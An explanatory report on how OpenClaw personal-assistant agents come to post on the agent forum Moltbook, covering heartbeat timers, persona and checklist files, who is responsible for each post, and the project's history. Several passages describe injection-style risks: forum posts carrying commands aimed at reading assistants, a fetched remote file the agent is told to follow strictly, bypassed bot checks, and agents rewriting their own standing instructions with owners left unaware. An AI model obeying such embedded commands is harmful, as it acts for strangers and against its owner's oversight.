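# Personal-Assistant Agents such as OpenClaw on Agent Forums: How They Got There, Why They Keep Returning and Who Decides What They Post

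## What a persistent assistant is and what an agent forum is

A persistent assistant is a program that runs all the time on its owner's computer or server, uses a language model to act, and exchanges messages with its owner through ordinary apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The most used open-source one is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under an earlier name, in November 2025. An agent forum is a website where such programs write the posts and people look on. The main example, Moltbook, opened on 28 January 2026, and within days many OpenClaw owners had told their assistants to join it. The assistants kept returning at all hours to post about debugging, whether they were conscious, and their owners. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether the posts should be attributed to the assistant, its owner, or whoever wrote the instructions the assistant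 follows.

### How an assistant differs from a chatbot

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then on examples of the answers they want. The model retains nothing from one run to the next, so anything meant to affect its output has to be in the text that the surrounding software sends it. This text is called the context, which the *Context* page of OpenClaw's documentation defines as "everything OpenClaw sends to the model for a run".

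A tool is an action, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or running a command, that the surrounding software performs when the model outputs a request for it in a fixed format. A turn is one run of the model, from the message that starts it to the final reply. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the software receives a message, assembles the context, runs the model, carries out any tool requests, sends the reply and saves a record. An API (application programming interface) is a set of web addresses and message formats that lets one program use another's service without a screen or buttons.

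Ordinary chatbots have most of these parts too, and the large commercial ones now come with tools and some memory. But a chatbot mostly runs when a person opens a page and types. OpenClaw has a process called the gateway, which stays running and connects the model to messaging apps, tools and a scheduler. The owner grants access to the tools, which may include email, a calendar or online purchases.

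The assistant keeps files on disk between conversations. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) describes the main ones: USER.md holds facts about the owner, SOUL.md sets out the assistant's character and principles, and a memory combines long-term notes with daily logs. These files have no effect until the software loads them into the context, and OpenClaw loads several of them at every turn.

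The gateway can also start a turn without receiving a message. It does so on a timer, every 30 minutes by default, and OpenClaw calls such a turn a heartbeat. For a forum, this is the most important feature, because a program that only answers messages would visit once, when its owner told it to, and not return.

### Moltbook as a visitor sees it

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison described Moltbook two days after it opened, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). The front page carried the heading "A Social Network for AI Agents" and, beneath it, "Humans welcome to observe". The layout is close to Reddit's, with posts grouped into topic boards called submolts and comments listed under each post. Early boards included m/todayilearned, for practical discoveries, and m/blesstheirhearts, for fond stories about owners. Agents vote posts and comments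 up or down, and Wieczorek notes that each vote moves the author's "karma" score by one.

People can read nearly everything on Moltbook, but the site has no button for posting because posts arrive through the API. An owner starts the sign-up by sending the assistant one line with a link to a file of instructions on Moltbook's server. The assistant registers an account and sends back a claim link, and the owner confirms ownership with a public post on X.

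The forum is still running, and Meta bought it in March 2026. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, recorded 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October, of which only 214,000 had a verified link to a person. Both figures come from Moltbook, and neither counts active users. The site also listed more than 33,000 boards, but 80% of the posts in Exame's recent sample were in one, "general".

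### One post, from the timer to the page

In an invented case from February 2026, Ines repairs bicycles, and her OpenClaw assistant, which she named Tarn, handles the shop's email and invoices. At 10:30 the gateway's timer starts a heartbeat. Several people's words influence what happens next.

1. The model's developers trained it long before Ines installed anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blog post from the forum's first days, points out that Reddit is a major source of training data, so a model placed in a Reddit-like setting should be good at sounding like a Reddit user with no further help.

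2. OpenClaw's programmers wrote the text that opens the context. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists its parts, among them the available tools and a short safety reminder, which the same page calls advisory. They also wrote the message that starts the turn. In an earlier copy of the heartbeat page by OpenClaw, the gateway sends a default prompt in the place where a message from the owner would go. It directs the model to read a local checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and "Follow it strictly."

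3. Ines wrote, or approved, the persona file. Her SOUL.md asks for short, dry sentences and no customers' names. Such files are small beside the rest: in the sample printout that OpenClaw gives, SOUL.md takes up 912 characters of a system prompt of 38,412.

4. Ines also sent a message at ten past eight: "Next time you're on Moltbook, tell them about the double invoice." Heartbeats run by default in the assistant's main conversation, so her message is still in the context at 10:30. The default prompt warns against inferring or repeating old tasks from earlier chats, and a vaguer remark from Ines might have had no effect.

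5. Moltbook's operators wrote the next piece. When Tarn joined, it copied a line from the forum's instructions into HEARTBEAT.md: if enough time has passed since the last check, fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook and follow it. "Enough" meant four hours in the text that Willison copied on 30 January, and 30 minutes in the version that Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, quote from their study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts. The model requests the file, the gateway fetches it, and the forum's routine enters the context: check the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps post. The forum's instructions include encouragement as well, such as "be the friend who shows up".

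6. Other agents, and the people behind them, wrote the feed. This morning it holds a complaint from an assistant that forgot something when its software compressed its history.

The model then writes a post titled "Same invoice, two numbers", which reads: "A supplier billed my human twice for one crate of chains. I was matching invoices by number. Match by amount and date too. I'd have caught it sooner, but the first one went when my history was compressed." The gateway sends the title, the text and the name of a board, m/todayilearned, to Moltbook's API. Moltbook may reply with a small puzzle meant to show that the poster is a language model, and it publishes the post once it has an answer. The model ends its turn with the reply HEARTBEAT_OK, which the gateway discards. With default settings nothing appears on Ines's phone, and unless she asks, she will first see the post on Moltbook, like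 any other visitor.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a later design in which a note in a database replaces HEARTBEAT.md and the owner has to set up recurring checks. The same people's words would still reach the model, by slightly different routes.

### Three sources and the test for each

A standing instruction is text from the software, the forum or the owner that applies at every wake-up until somebody changes it. An owner nudge is a one-off message from the owner that causes or shapes a particular post. An owner can write both, so the difference between them is how long they last. For example, Ines wrote both her SOUL.md and her morning message, but only the SOUL.md will still apply tomorrow. A self-initiated choice is an action, topic or wording that no standing instruction or nudge asked for.

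The test is whether the post would have changed if a given text had been absent. A line is acting as a standing instruction if removing it would make the post disappear or come out differently, and would also change posts on other days. An owner's message is a nudge if, without it, this post would change but the assistant's usual posting would go on as before. A choice is self-initiated if the assistant would have made it without either the instruction or the message.

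Language models give varying output for the same input, so strictly the comparison is between two probabilities. For a text T and a feature F of the post, the effect of T is

P(F, with T in the context) − P(F, with T removed and all else the same).

If somebody ran Tarn's 10:30 turn 200 times, and the invoice came up in 95 of the 100 runs with Ines's message and 2 of the 100 without it, the message would explain the topic about as well as anything could. A single run without the message would show much less.

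Applied to Tarn's post, the test gives different answers for different features.

| Feature of the post | Text to remove | Likely result | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn was on Moltbook at 10:30 | The forum's line in HEARTBEAT.md | No visit | Standing instruction (forum) |
| Tarn posted instead of only reading | Ines's message | Perhaps a comment, perhaps nothing | Owner nudge, with help from the forum's file |
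| The subject was the invoice | Ines's message | Another subject | Owner nudge |
| The sentences are short and name no customer | SOUL.md | Longer, chattier text | Standing instruction (owner) |
| The post went to m/todayilearned | Any one of these texts | No change | Self-initiated choice |
| The last sentence mentions lost history | The other agent's complaint | The sentence goes | Self-initiated choice, prompted by something Tarn read |

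So "who decided on this post?" often has no single answer, because the decision to post, the topic and the wording can each come from a different source. People can argue at length about autonomy on Moltbook while having different features in mind. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation and risk on the forum, concludes that the human creator determines what the agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up through the configuration files. That fits Tarn's style and, on this morning, its topic. It fits less well when an owner's whole instruction is, in Astral Codex Ten's example, "Post about whatever you want", and the study acknowledges that some operators may give their agents a good deal of latitude.

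The label "self-initiated" does not require that the agent wanted anything. The model's training and a stranger's complaint caused Tarn's last sentence. Zerhoudi and colleagues say agents carry out the whole routine because language models follow instructions in their context. This may well be right, but it leaves open which text accounts for which part of a post. Some posts contain commands aimed at the assistants that will read them. An assistant that obeys is following neither its owner nor a standing instruction, yet it would be odd to credit it with initiative, so such posts are better set aside as attacks.

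An agent may take initiative because a standing instruction tells it to. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) varied the persona, model and rules of deployed agents. One of its rule files grants "FULL autonomy" on Moltbook and includes the line "Take initiative; better to engage than stay silent." An agent under that file may choose its own topics, but if it posts more often than it would without the file, whoever wrote the rules is responsible for the extra posts.

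Either of two texts can also be enough to prompt a post. If the forum's routine invites a post and the owner's file asks the assistant to be active on Moltbook, removing only one changes nothing, and a careless tester would conclude that the assistant posted of its own accord. Removing both together avoids this mistake.

Asking the assistant does not replace the test. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), six owners passed standard questions to their agents and returned the answers unedited. One agent replied that it posts when it has something it wants to say, "not on a schedule". It may well skip most opportunities to post, but if a timer starts the turns in which it finds something to say, the schedule is still part of the explanation. Its answer was also generated from a context that its owner's files helped to fill. The Astral Codex Ten blogger's agent was more careful.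 When asked whether its posts were genuine or imitation, it answered that they were a mixture and that it was not sure of the proportions.

An outsider cannot run the test on somebody else's assistant. The configuration files stay on owners' private machines and, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes, are not accessible from Moltbook. The owner's messages are not accessible there either. A visitor sees the finished post and has to infer the rest from its timing and content, or from what the owner is willing to tell. Researchers who set up their own assistants can run the test properly, but they are then studying assistants that no ordinary owner uses.

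### Accounts with no assistant behind them

Some Moltbook accounts are not run by persistent assistants. The forum's instruction file gives the commands for registering, posting and commenting, and anyone with an account key can type them or put them in a short script. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, an Associated Press report from the forum's second week, noted that some people appeared to be posing as AI. *When Agents Talk* describes people who got around the agent check to run high-volume spam. Moltbook's puzzle is a weak filter because a person or a script can pass it by using a language model to solve it.

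Before asking who decided what an assistant posted, we need to know whether an assistant runs the account. A script that sends the same advertisement every few minutes has no persona file or heartbeat, and its posts are its operator's. Counting them as the work of assistants following instructions would overstate the share of posting that comes from instructions, and counting a person's role-play as an assistant's would overstate how often assistants act on their own initiative.

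## History: from AutoGPT loops to OpenClaw

When Moltbook opened, programmers had been trying for almost three years to keep a language model working without a person typing each message. AutoGPT, which the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, was the first such program to catch the public's attention. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies autonomous agents, places it at the start of a shift from models that answer to models that control other software. Others had the same idea. *On AutoGPT*, a 2023 essay, mentions a venture capitalist who had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write a similar program.

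### How the loops of 2023 worked

After the user typed a goal, AutoGPT first prompted GPT-4 to describe an agent that could pursue it. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* uses a vegan chocolate recipe as its example. The prompt called for five goals and a name that fit the role and ended in "GPT", and it included a sample of the desired output. The name served as a reminder of the role on later passes.

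AutoGPT then ran in a loop. A writer at the investment firm Sequoia Capital read the code and found a simple core consisting of an initial prompt, a set of actions, a message history and a workspace for files. On each pass, AutoGPT sent the model the prompt and the history, and the model returned some reasoning and an action, such as a web search. The program carried out the action and added the result to the history. The loop ended when the model reported that it had finished or the user stopped it.

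Every pass cost money, because OpenAI charged by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. GPT-4 could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time, a limit known as its context window. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, assumed that each step filled the window, with 80% of the tokens going in and 20% coming out:

6,400 × $0.03/1,000 + 1,600 × $0.06/1,000 = $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288

A simple task could take 50 steps and cost $14.40. This estimate assumes a full context window at every step, which is close to accurate. Suppose the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each output adds 1,600 to the history. The input then reaches 6,400 tokens by the fifth step, before counting any web pages the program fetched.

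Users often paid for runs that accomplished nothing. A New Atlas reporter who tried AutoGPT about a month after its release found its opening plans extremely impressive, but the program tended to get stuck in a loop at some point. Analytics India Magazine collected similar complaints, one from a user who had paid for the loops and another from a user for whom AutoGPT had completed none of the tasks. Jina AI's *Auto-GPT Unmasked* lists the same two faults, cost and looping, though Jina AI had its own AI products to sell. These accounts agree with one another, but they are anecdotes from people experimenting with a new tool, and nobody quoted in them measured a failure rate.

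The design probably made looping likely. The model had little to go on except its own record. If a search failed and the record did not show why, the most probable next action was another similar search, and no outside check broke the pattern. Once the context window was full, the program had to leave out older results, so the model could also repeat work that the user had already paid for.

### What had changed by late 2025

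A few days after Moltbook opened, Binns (2026) argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that both felt new but weren't really. This is largely right for OpenClaw, since most of its parts had predecessors. AutoGPT was followed by toolkits for developers, such as AutoGen and LangGraph, and by 2025 companies were selling agents that worked. In Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish writer looking back on a year with such programs names Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, all paid services.

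Better models made the biggest difference to the old loop. If a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a run without mistakes is p⁵⁰, or about 8% when p is 0.95 and about 61% when p is 0.99. A small gain per step can therefore make an unreliable agent useful. The formula underestimates the success of agents that notice and repair their mistakes, but they also benefit from higher accuracy per step. Steinberger's own project is modest evidence that better models helped. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that he built the first version over a weekend with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

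The interface also changed. AutoGPT's users started a run and watched it, whereas OpenClaw's owners messaged the assistant on WhatsApp or Telegram, as they would a person. *ASTELD* credits OpenClaw with making autonomous agents accessible to non-technical users for the first time. That seems too generous for the early months. Willison marvelled at the adoption because the program was so awkward to set up, and the Xataka writer recalls struggling a good deal with the command line. OpenClaw made it easy to talk to an assistant that somebody had already installed.

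AutoGPT could also write files, but OpenClaw gave a standing role to a fixed set of them, including SOUL.md. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists seven of these files, all of which the assistant can edit with its ordinary file tools. An owner can therefore stop the program, restart it a week later and get an assistant with much the same character and memories.

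The last change was to start the agent on a timer. AutoGPT ran in a continuous loop until the model judged that it was finished. OpenClaw's heartbeat starts turns on a schedule, and they are normally short. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that ran OpenClaw agents around the clock on separate virtual machines, lists the heartbeat as one of two mechanisms that let them act autonomously. A turn can still go wrong or run long, but the assistant can start again half an hour later without an unfinished goal.

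The timer made the assistant's cost easier to foresee, since an owner can lengthen the interval or shorten the files, but it did not make the assistant cheap. The default interval gives 48 heartbeats a day, and filling the context window each time at GPT-4's 2023 prices would have cost $13.82 a day, nearly as much as BeInCrypto's single AutoGPT task. Xataka concluded after a year that the software was free but the tokens cost money.

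### Five names in ten weeks

Steinberger founded PSPDFKit, a company that makes software for handling documents, sold it in 2021 and then took about three years off. His new project began as a relay that passed WhatsApp messages to a program. Willison (2026) later traced the project's names through saved versions of its README, the page that introduces a project to visitors. The subtitles in those versions show that its purpose changed too.

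| Date | Name in the README | Subtitle |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | WhatsApp Relay CLI (Twilio) |
| 3 December | CLAWDIS | WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents |
| 19 December | CLAWDIS | Personal AI Assistant |
| 4 January 2026 | CLAWDBOT, soon Clawdbot | Personal AI Assistant |
| 27 January | Moltbot | Personal AI Assistant |
| 30 January | OpenClaw | Personal AI Assistant |

The name Clawdbot is usually dated to 2 January, two days before the README changed. Accounts also differ on the first name. Weidener and colleagues start with ClawdBot and leave out the two earlier names, while Steinberger's announcement of the final name starts with "Clawd", the lobster persona of his own assistant, named as a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. The saved versions are better evidence than the project lore page in OpenClaw's documentation, where someone has replaced earlier names with the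 final one, so that the community appears to have chosen "OpenClaw" three days earlier than it did.

Anthropic objected to the lobster pun in the project's name on trademark grounds, and on 27 January Steinberger and the project's followers settled on Moltbot in a 5 a.m. discussion on the chat service Discord. Steinberger never liked the sound of it. Three days later, after a trademark search, he changed it to OpenClaw.

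The heartbeat is older than most of these names. A README from the CLAWDIS period already describes a setting for the minutes between heartbeats, with 10 as its example, and a command that triggers one by hand. The program then connected an owner's messaging account to a model, and there was no agent forum for it to visit.

### Moltbook opens

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January, the day after the assistant's name changed to Moltbot. He said that his own assistant had built the site and that he had not written any of its code. Weidener and colleagues describe the forum and the assistant as separate projects with a technical link. OpenClaw's programmers did not have to add anything for Moltbook, because the assistants could already fetch a web page, keep instructions in a file and wake on a timer.

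Left alone, the agents would not have used those abilities to socialise. *OpenLife* (2026), a project that tries to turn OpenClaw into a form of artificial life, first had to remove several defaults, including the description of the agent as an assistant and a habit of staying silent unless addressed. Its designers had an interest in stressing how much they changed, but these defaults fit the heartbeat's original job of checking whether the owner needed anything. The push towards a forum had to come from outside the software, from an owner or from Schlicht's instruction files.

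Moltbook probably did not cause the first rush to OpenClaw. *Agents Unleashed* connects the project's rise to a late-January post on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. On 30 January, when the forum was two days old, OpenClaw already claimed over 100,000 stars on GitHub and two million visitors in a single week. After that, each drew attention to the other, and a cryptocurrency called MOLT, whose price rose by more than 1,800% in a day, added to the publicity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early February that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not.

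Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved the team into its AI division, Superintelligence Labs. Meta has since controlled the files containing the instructions for assistants to return to the forum, while another organisation has maintained the software that wakes them.

### What stars and downloads show

GitHub is a site where programmers publish code, and users can bookmark a project by starring it. OpenClaw gained stars about as fast as any project has.

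- 30 January: 114,000, as Willison noted when he first wrote about Moltbook.
- Early February: over 179,000, in the count by Weidener and colleagues.
- Mid-February: 196,000, by which time Willison also counted 600 contributors.
- 2 March: 247,000, with 47,700 forks, which are copies that people make in order to change the code.

Stars measure attention. A person can star a project with one click, without installing it, and few people remove the star when they lose interest. Someone who starred OpenClaw, installed it and deleted it the same evening counts the same as someone whose assistant has run ever since.

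Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they are easy to misread. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) counts people in its title, but its text reports 4.7 million downloads in one week. A person who updates the program downloads it again. OpenClaw shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before its summer pause, about three a week, so one person who installed every update on one assistant could account for three downloads in a week. Automated systems that build and test software also download packages.

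The foundation that now looks after the project claims 4.5 million "new claws" a week. This is close to the download figure, so it is probably the same kind of count. Taken literally, it would mean nearly 60 million new assistants in three months, which is hard to believe.

Code contributions are better evidence that people work with the program. Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new. Some caution is still needed, because many contributors have an AI write the change, and Steinberger likes to call pull requests (proposed changes to the code) "prompt requests". None of these figures measures how many assistants were running on a given day, or how many owners ever sent theirs to a forum.

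Adoption was more visible in China. Developers there adapted OpenClaw to work with DeepSeek's models and domestic messaging apps, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. In March, according to Xataka, people queued in Shenzhen to have it installed. At the time, the central government was restricting its use in state bodies and banks. Tencent later supplied full-time maintainers.

### Who looks after OpenClaw

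On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that both Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had courted him, and *Chancen der KI*, an interview in the Austrian business magazine trend, adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw could have become a huge company but that he had already spent 13 years building a company. He wanted to make "an agent that even my mum can use" and thought he needed access to the newest models to do it. OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source.

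The foundation took some months to launch. Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page on a job-listings site, dates it to 8 July 2026. That is a weak source, but the date is consistent with the foundation's own announcement, which describes an event on 11 August as upcoming. The foundation, an American non-profit with paid staff, now oversees OpenClaw. Its donors include the University of Michigan, which is the largest, and OpenAI.

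OpenClaw's independence is debatable. The licence lets anyone copy and change the code, more than 30 organisations work with the foundation, and OpenAI has promised to keep the project open. But according to the announcement, Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones", while leading a team inside OpenAI that works on shared product improvements. Those technical decisions include the default heartbeat prompt and interval. An employee of OpenAI, a donor, therefore decides on text that reaches a very large number of assistants, though any owner can change it on their own machine.

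### Version 2.0 and the rivals

OpenClaw 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, came out on 30 August after nearly seven weeks without a release. The team had set out to simplify installation and ended up reworking most of the program. TechSpot (2026) reports more than 16,000 merged pull requests, roughly half of all those in the project's history. Owners got a rebuilt browser app and shared sessions, which let several people work with one assistant. Shared sessions complicate matters for forums, because an assistant's "owner" may now be a team. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) later added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

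By then OpenClaw had competition. Techzine asked whether version 2.0 would make it relevant again, and OpenClaw's documentation now has a page comparing OpenClaw with a rival, Hermes Agent. The Xataka writer, who had "killed" several OpenClaws, has come to like Hermes.

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is also open source. Like OpenClaw, it has a scheduled check-in called a heartbeat, but OpenClaw's runs by default, whereas in Hermes the user has to set the interval and write the instruction. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the user types a line such as "/heartbeat every 10m", followed by an instruction, and the program repeats that instruction in the same conversation whenever the conversation is idle. The shortest interval is a minute. If the program misses several heartbeats, it runs only one, and the prompt tells the model to stop when nothing meaningful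 has changed. Hermes also has cron jobs, tasks set for particular times, which each start in a fresh session and suit standing work.

Other programs that owners run themselves include NanoClaw, which keeps each assistant in an isolated container, and ZeroClaw. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* describes the latter as a single program file that connects to more than 70 model providers and 30 messaging channels. Larger companies have built on OpenClaw directly. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs it with one command alongside NVIDIA's own models, and Microsoft's Scout uses OpenClaw's code for office agents. Google and Meta have their own products, Gemini Spark and the Muse agent. OpenAI's dots work day and night on OpenAI's servers, so the owner doesn't have to keep a computer running or look after the files on it.

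In principle, a forum like Moltbook can use any assistant that fetches web pages and wakes without a message from its owner. OpenClaw still dominates the evidence because it came first and because owners and researchers can read its code and files. Steinberger himself seems to have moved on from OpenClaw. When the magazine trend asked him in the autumn of 2026 what his agents were doing, he first said that his personal agent, Dots, had pointed out a clash in his calendar that morning.

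## Software documentation: how an assistant wakes itself

OpenClaw's documentation describes in detail how a heartbeat works, and the project's programmers have rewritten it many times. The July 2026 version is the best starting point because it covers each step and still relies on HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist file that assistants had when Moltbook opened. Like every version, it describes the program on its default settings, nearly all of which an owner can change.

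### One heartbeat from start to finish

OpenClaw's timer wakes the assistant every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the owner reaches Anthropic's models with a login token, for example by reusing the login of Anthropic's command-line program. Owners can also set the interval themselves. The project does not explain the difference, but such logins usually belong to a subscription with a usage limit, so the longer interval probably protects the owner's allowance.

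When the timer goes off, the gateway makes several checks before it calls the model. A heartbeat that fails one of them costs nothing.

- If the owner has set active hours, such as 9:00 to 22:00, the gateway skips heartbeats outside them. Without that setting they run all night.
- If the assistant is busy with a reply or a scheduled job, the gateway puts the heartbeat off and tries again later.
- If HEARTBEAT.md exists but holds only blank lines, headings, comments or empty checkboxes, the gateway skips the heartbeat.
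- If the owner has switched off every kind of heartbeat output, the gateway skips it too.

Otherwise the gateway sends the model a prompt. The main instruction is "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists (workspace context). Follow it strictly." The rest is a warning about old tasks and an instruction to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. An owner can replace the whole prompt.

The gateway sends this prompt word for word as a user message. Chat models receive their input as a series of messages, each labelled with its sender, and developers train them to act on messages labelled "user", which normally come from the person they are working for. The system prompt has a section on heartbeats, so the model has the information to tell the timer's prompt from a message that person wrote. The instruction to follow the file still applies to every line in it, including the entry that Moltbook asked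 assistants to add in its instructions.

OpenClaw normally loads HEARTBEAT.md into the context with SOUL.md and the other workspace files, so the model rarely needs a tool to read it. When OpenClaw runs the model through OpenAI's Codex program, the gateway instead adds an instruction for the model to open the file first.

A heartbeat is a full turn, so the model can use the same tools as in a chat. Unless the owner has set another limit, the gateway stops the turn after ten minutes, or sooner if heartbeats are less than ten minutes apart. Ten minutes is plenty of time to read a feed and write a comment.

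When the model has finished, the gateway removes HEARTBEAT_OK if it appears at the start or end of the reply, and discards the remaining text if it is 300 characters or shorter. A marker in the middle of a reply has no effect. Suppose Tarn, the invented bicycle-shop assistant, ends a heartbeat with "Commented on two Moltbook posts, nothing urgent in the inbox. HEARTBEAT_OK". The gateway would drop the whole reply, and Ines would never see the sentence about Moltbook. The marker means that the assistant has nothing to tell the owner, even if it has done something. An owner who wants to know more can look in the session transcript, which can still hold these turns, although OpenClaw's browser chat hides the heartbeat prompts and the bare acknowledgements.

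### What the instructions leave open

Even when told to "follow it strictly", the model has to judge whether anything "needs attention", and many checklists are vague. OpenClaw's own sample checklist includes a light daytime check-in if nothing else is pending, and the model has to decide what counts as pending.

The assistant has the most freedom when HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist file, is missing, because the heartbeat still runs and "the model decides what to do". If the file exists but is empty, the gateway skips the heartbeat. An owner who deletes the file to keep the assistant quiet, instead of emptying it, therefore pays for up to 48 model runs a day.

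Of OpenClaw's defaults, a heartbeat without a checklist comes closest to inviting the assistant to act freely. A timer starts the turn, and no checklist gives the assistant a subject. In practice, the July prompt narrows the choice considerably because it rules out old tasks and supplies a ready-made reply for ending the turn. The context also usually contains the persona file and the recent conversation. A forum visit on such a turn would count as self-initiated only if none of those texts contained a request for it.

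### Tasks with their own intervals, and cron jobs

In January 2026 the checklist was plain text, so an entry such as "visit the forum if four hours have passed" depended on the model to remember or record its last visit and work out the time since. The owner also paid for a turn every half hour, even when no visit was due.

By late April OpenClaw had documented a tasks block, a structured part of HEARTBEAT.md in which each task has a name, an interval and a prompt. The sample has an inbox check every 30 minutes and a calendar scan every two hours. The gateway compares each interval with the time since that task last ran and puts only the due tasks into the prompt, followed by any other text in the file. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the inbox check is due at all 48 heartbeats in a day and the calendar scan at 12. If the block held only a forum visit every four hours, six heartbeats a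 day would reach the model and the gateway would skip the other 42. The gateway updates a task's last-run time only after the heartbeat finishes normally, so it retries interrupted tasks.

With a tasks block, the timing of a visit depends on a number in the file and on whether the assistant is busy, instead of the model's judgment. With a plain-text entry, the model could misjudge the time and visit late or twice.

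OpenClaw, like Hermes, also runs tasks at set times with cron jobs, named after a Unix scheduling program. *Cron vs Heartbeat*, an older OpenClaw guide, recommends a heartbeat for checking the inbox every half hour, because one turn can cover several such checks. It recommends cron for a report at nine sharp or a long weekly analysis. Cron also handles one-time reminders, such as one for a meeting in ten minutes, and the job then deletes itself.

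For forum posts, the main difference is that a heartbeat starts with a general prompt, while a cron job has its own instruction. A cron job can also start in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. If Ines scheduled a job to post a repair tip on Moltbook at six each evening, her instruction would set the time, the place and the kind of post, and the model would choose the tip. Cron jobs are thus among the clearest cases of standing instruction. A quiet period set for heartbeats doesn't necessarily stop cron jobs, because a later release lets jobs in the main session run during it.

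An owner can also start a heartbeat by hand with a command that adds a line of text and wakes the assistant at once. A post from that turn would look like any other heartbeat post on the forum, even though the owner had just asked for it.

### A checklist that the assistant can rewrite

HEARTBEAT.md was an ordinary file, so the assistant could edit it. In January, OpenClaw said the assistant could do this "if you ask it to". Owners who didn't want to ask each time could add a line to the heartbeat prompt telling the assistant to replace a stale checklist with a better one.

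The later database note, which OpenClaw calls the monitor scratch, is easier to rewrite. The assistant ends a heartbeat by calling a reporting tool, and that call can include new text that replaces the whole note for all future heartbeats, even if the owner hasn't asked for the change.

The model can write a standing instruction itself. If Tarn added "look for new posts about invoices" to its note on Monday, the line would also influence its visits on Tuesday and Wednesday. Whose initiative this was depends on why Tarn added the line. Ines might have asked for it, or a forum's file might have recommended it. If neither had, Tarn's later visits would follow from its own choice, made once and then repeated by the timer. This last case is probably uncommon, because test agents have seldom used these features unprompted.

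### How the defaults changed

The heartbeat that brought assistants back to Moltbook had been on by default for only three weeks when the forum opened. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025), dated 27 December, heartbeats ran only if the owner set an interval, and the prompt was the single word HEARTBEAT. Both settings were the same in the 5 January 2026 version of *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). In the 7 January version, the interval was 30 minutes unless the owner changed it, and the prompt was longer.

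| Date of the documentation | Default interval | Default prompt in substance | Default destination of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 and 5 January 2026 | None | The word HEARTBEAT | The last chat the assistant used |
| 7 and 13 January 2026 | 30 minutes | Read HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks, sometimes check on the owner in the daytime | The last chat the assistant used |
| Late April and July 2026 | 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins | Read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly, leave old tasks alone | None |
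| October 2026 | 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins | Follow the note in the database, set up recurring tasks as scheduled jobs, leave old tasks alone | The owner's direct messages |

The January prompt left the model much more to decide than later versions do. The project described it on 13 January as "intentionally broad" and describes the current one as "intentionally narrow". Assistants that joined Moltbook in its first days probably ran on the broad prompt, although the programmers could have changed it in the two weeks before the forum opened. The programmers introduced the strict wording between 13 January and late April, so an assistant in February, such as Tarn, could have received either version. The broad prompt would have given Ines's morning request more weight, because it told the model to consider outstanding tasks.

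The July page still describes the prompt as broad and explains two phrases that no longer appear in it. Somebody evidently changed the prompt without updating the explanation. The documentation is good evidence of what the programmers intended but weaker evidence of what a particular assistant received on a particular day, especially since owners update their software at different times.

OpenClaw also changed its rule for when an assistant stays silent. In December the gateway discarded any reply containing HEARTBEAT_OK, so an urgent warning that mentioned the marker would have been lost. From 4 January it discarded a reply only if the marker came at the start or end and the rest was no longer than 30 characters. By 13 January the limit was 300 characters, so a reply with a sentence or two about a forum visit could be discarded.

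The default destination for alerts has changed twice. At first they went to the last chat the assistant had used, which could be a group. A changelog entry for the program once called CLAWDIS records that in late February the developers switched the default to no outside delivery and blocked heartbeat messages to private chats, to stop leaks and spam. OpenClaw (2026) announced with the next release that heartbeats could again write to private chats if the owner chose one as the destination. The August release, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), sent alerts only to the owner. If the gateway can't find an owner to write to, it now skips the routine heartbeat.

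For about six months, an owner on default settings received nothing from heartbeats, not even alerts. An owner who gets a message saying "someone on Moltbook asked about our invoices" can nudge the agent by answering, which may influence its next post. Without the message, owners had to visit the forum or ask the agent to learn what was happening there.

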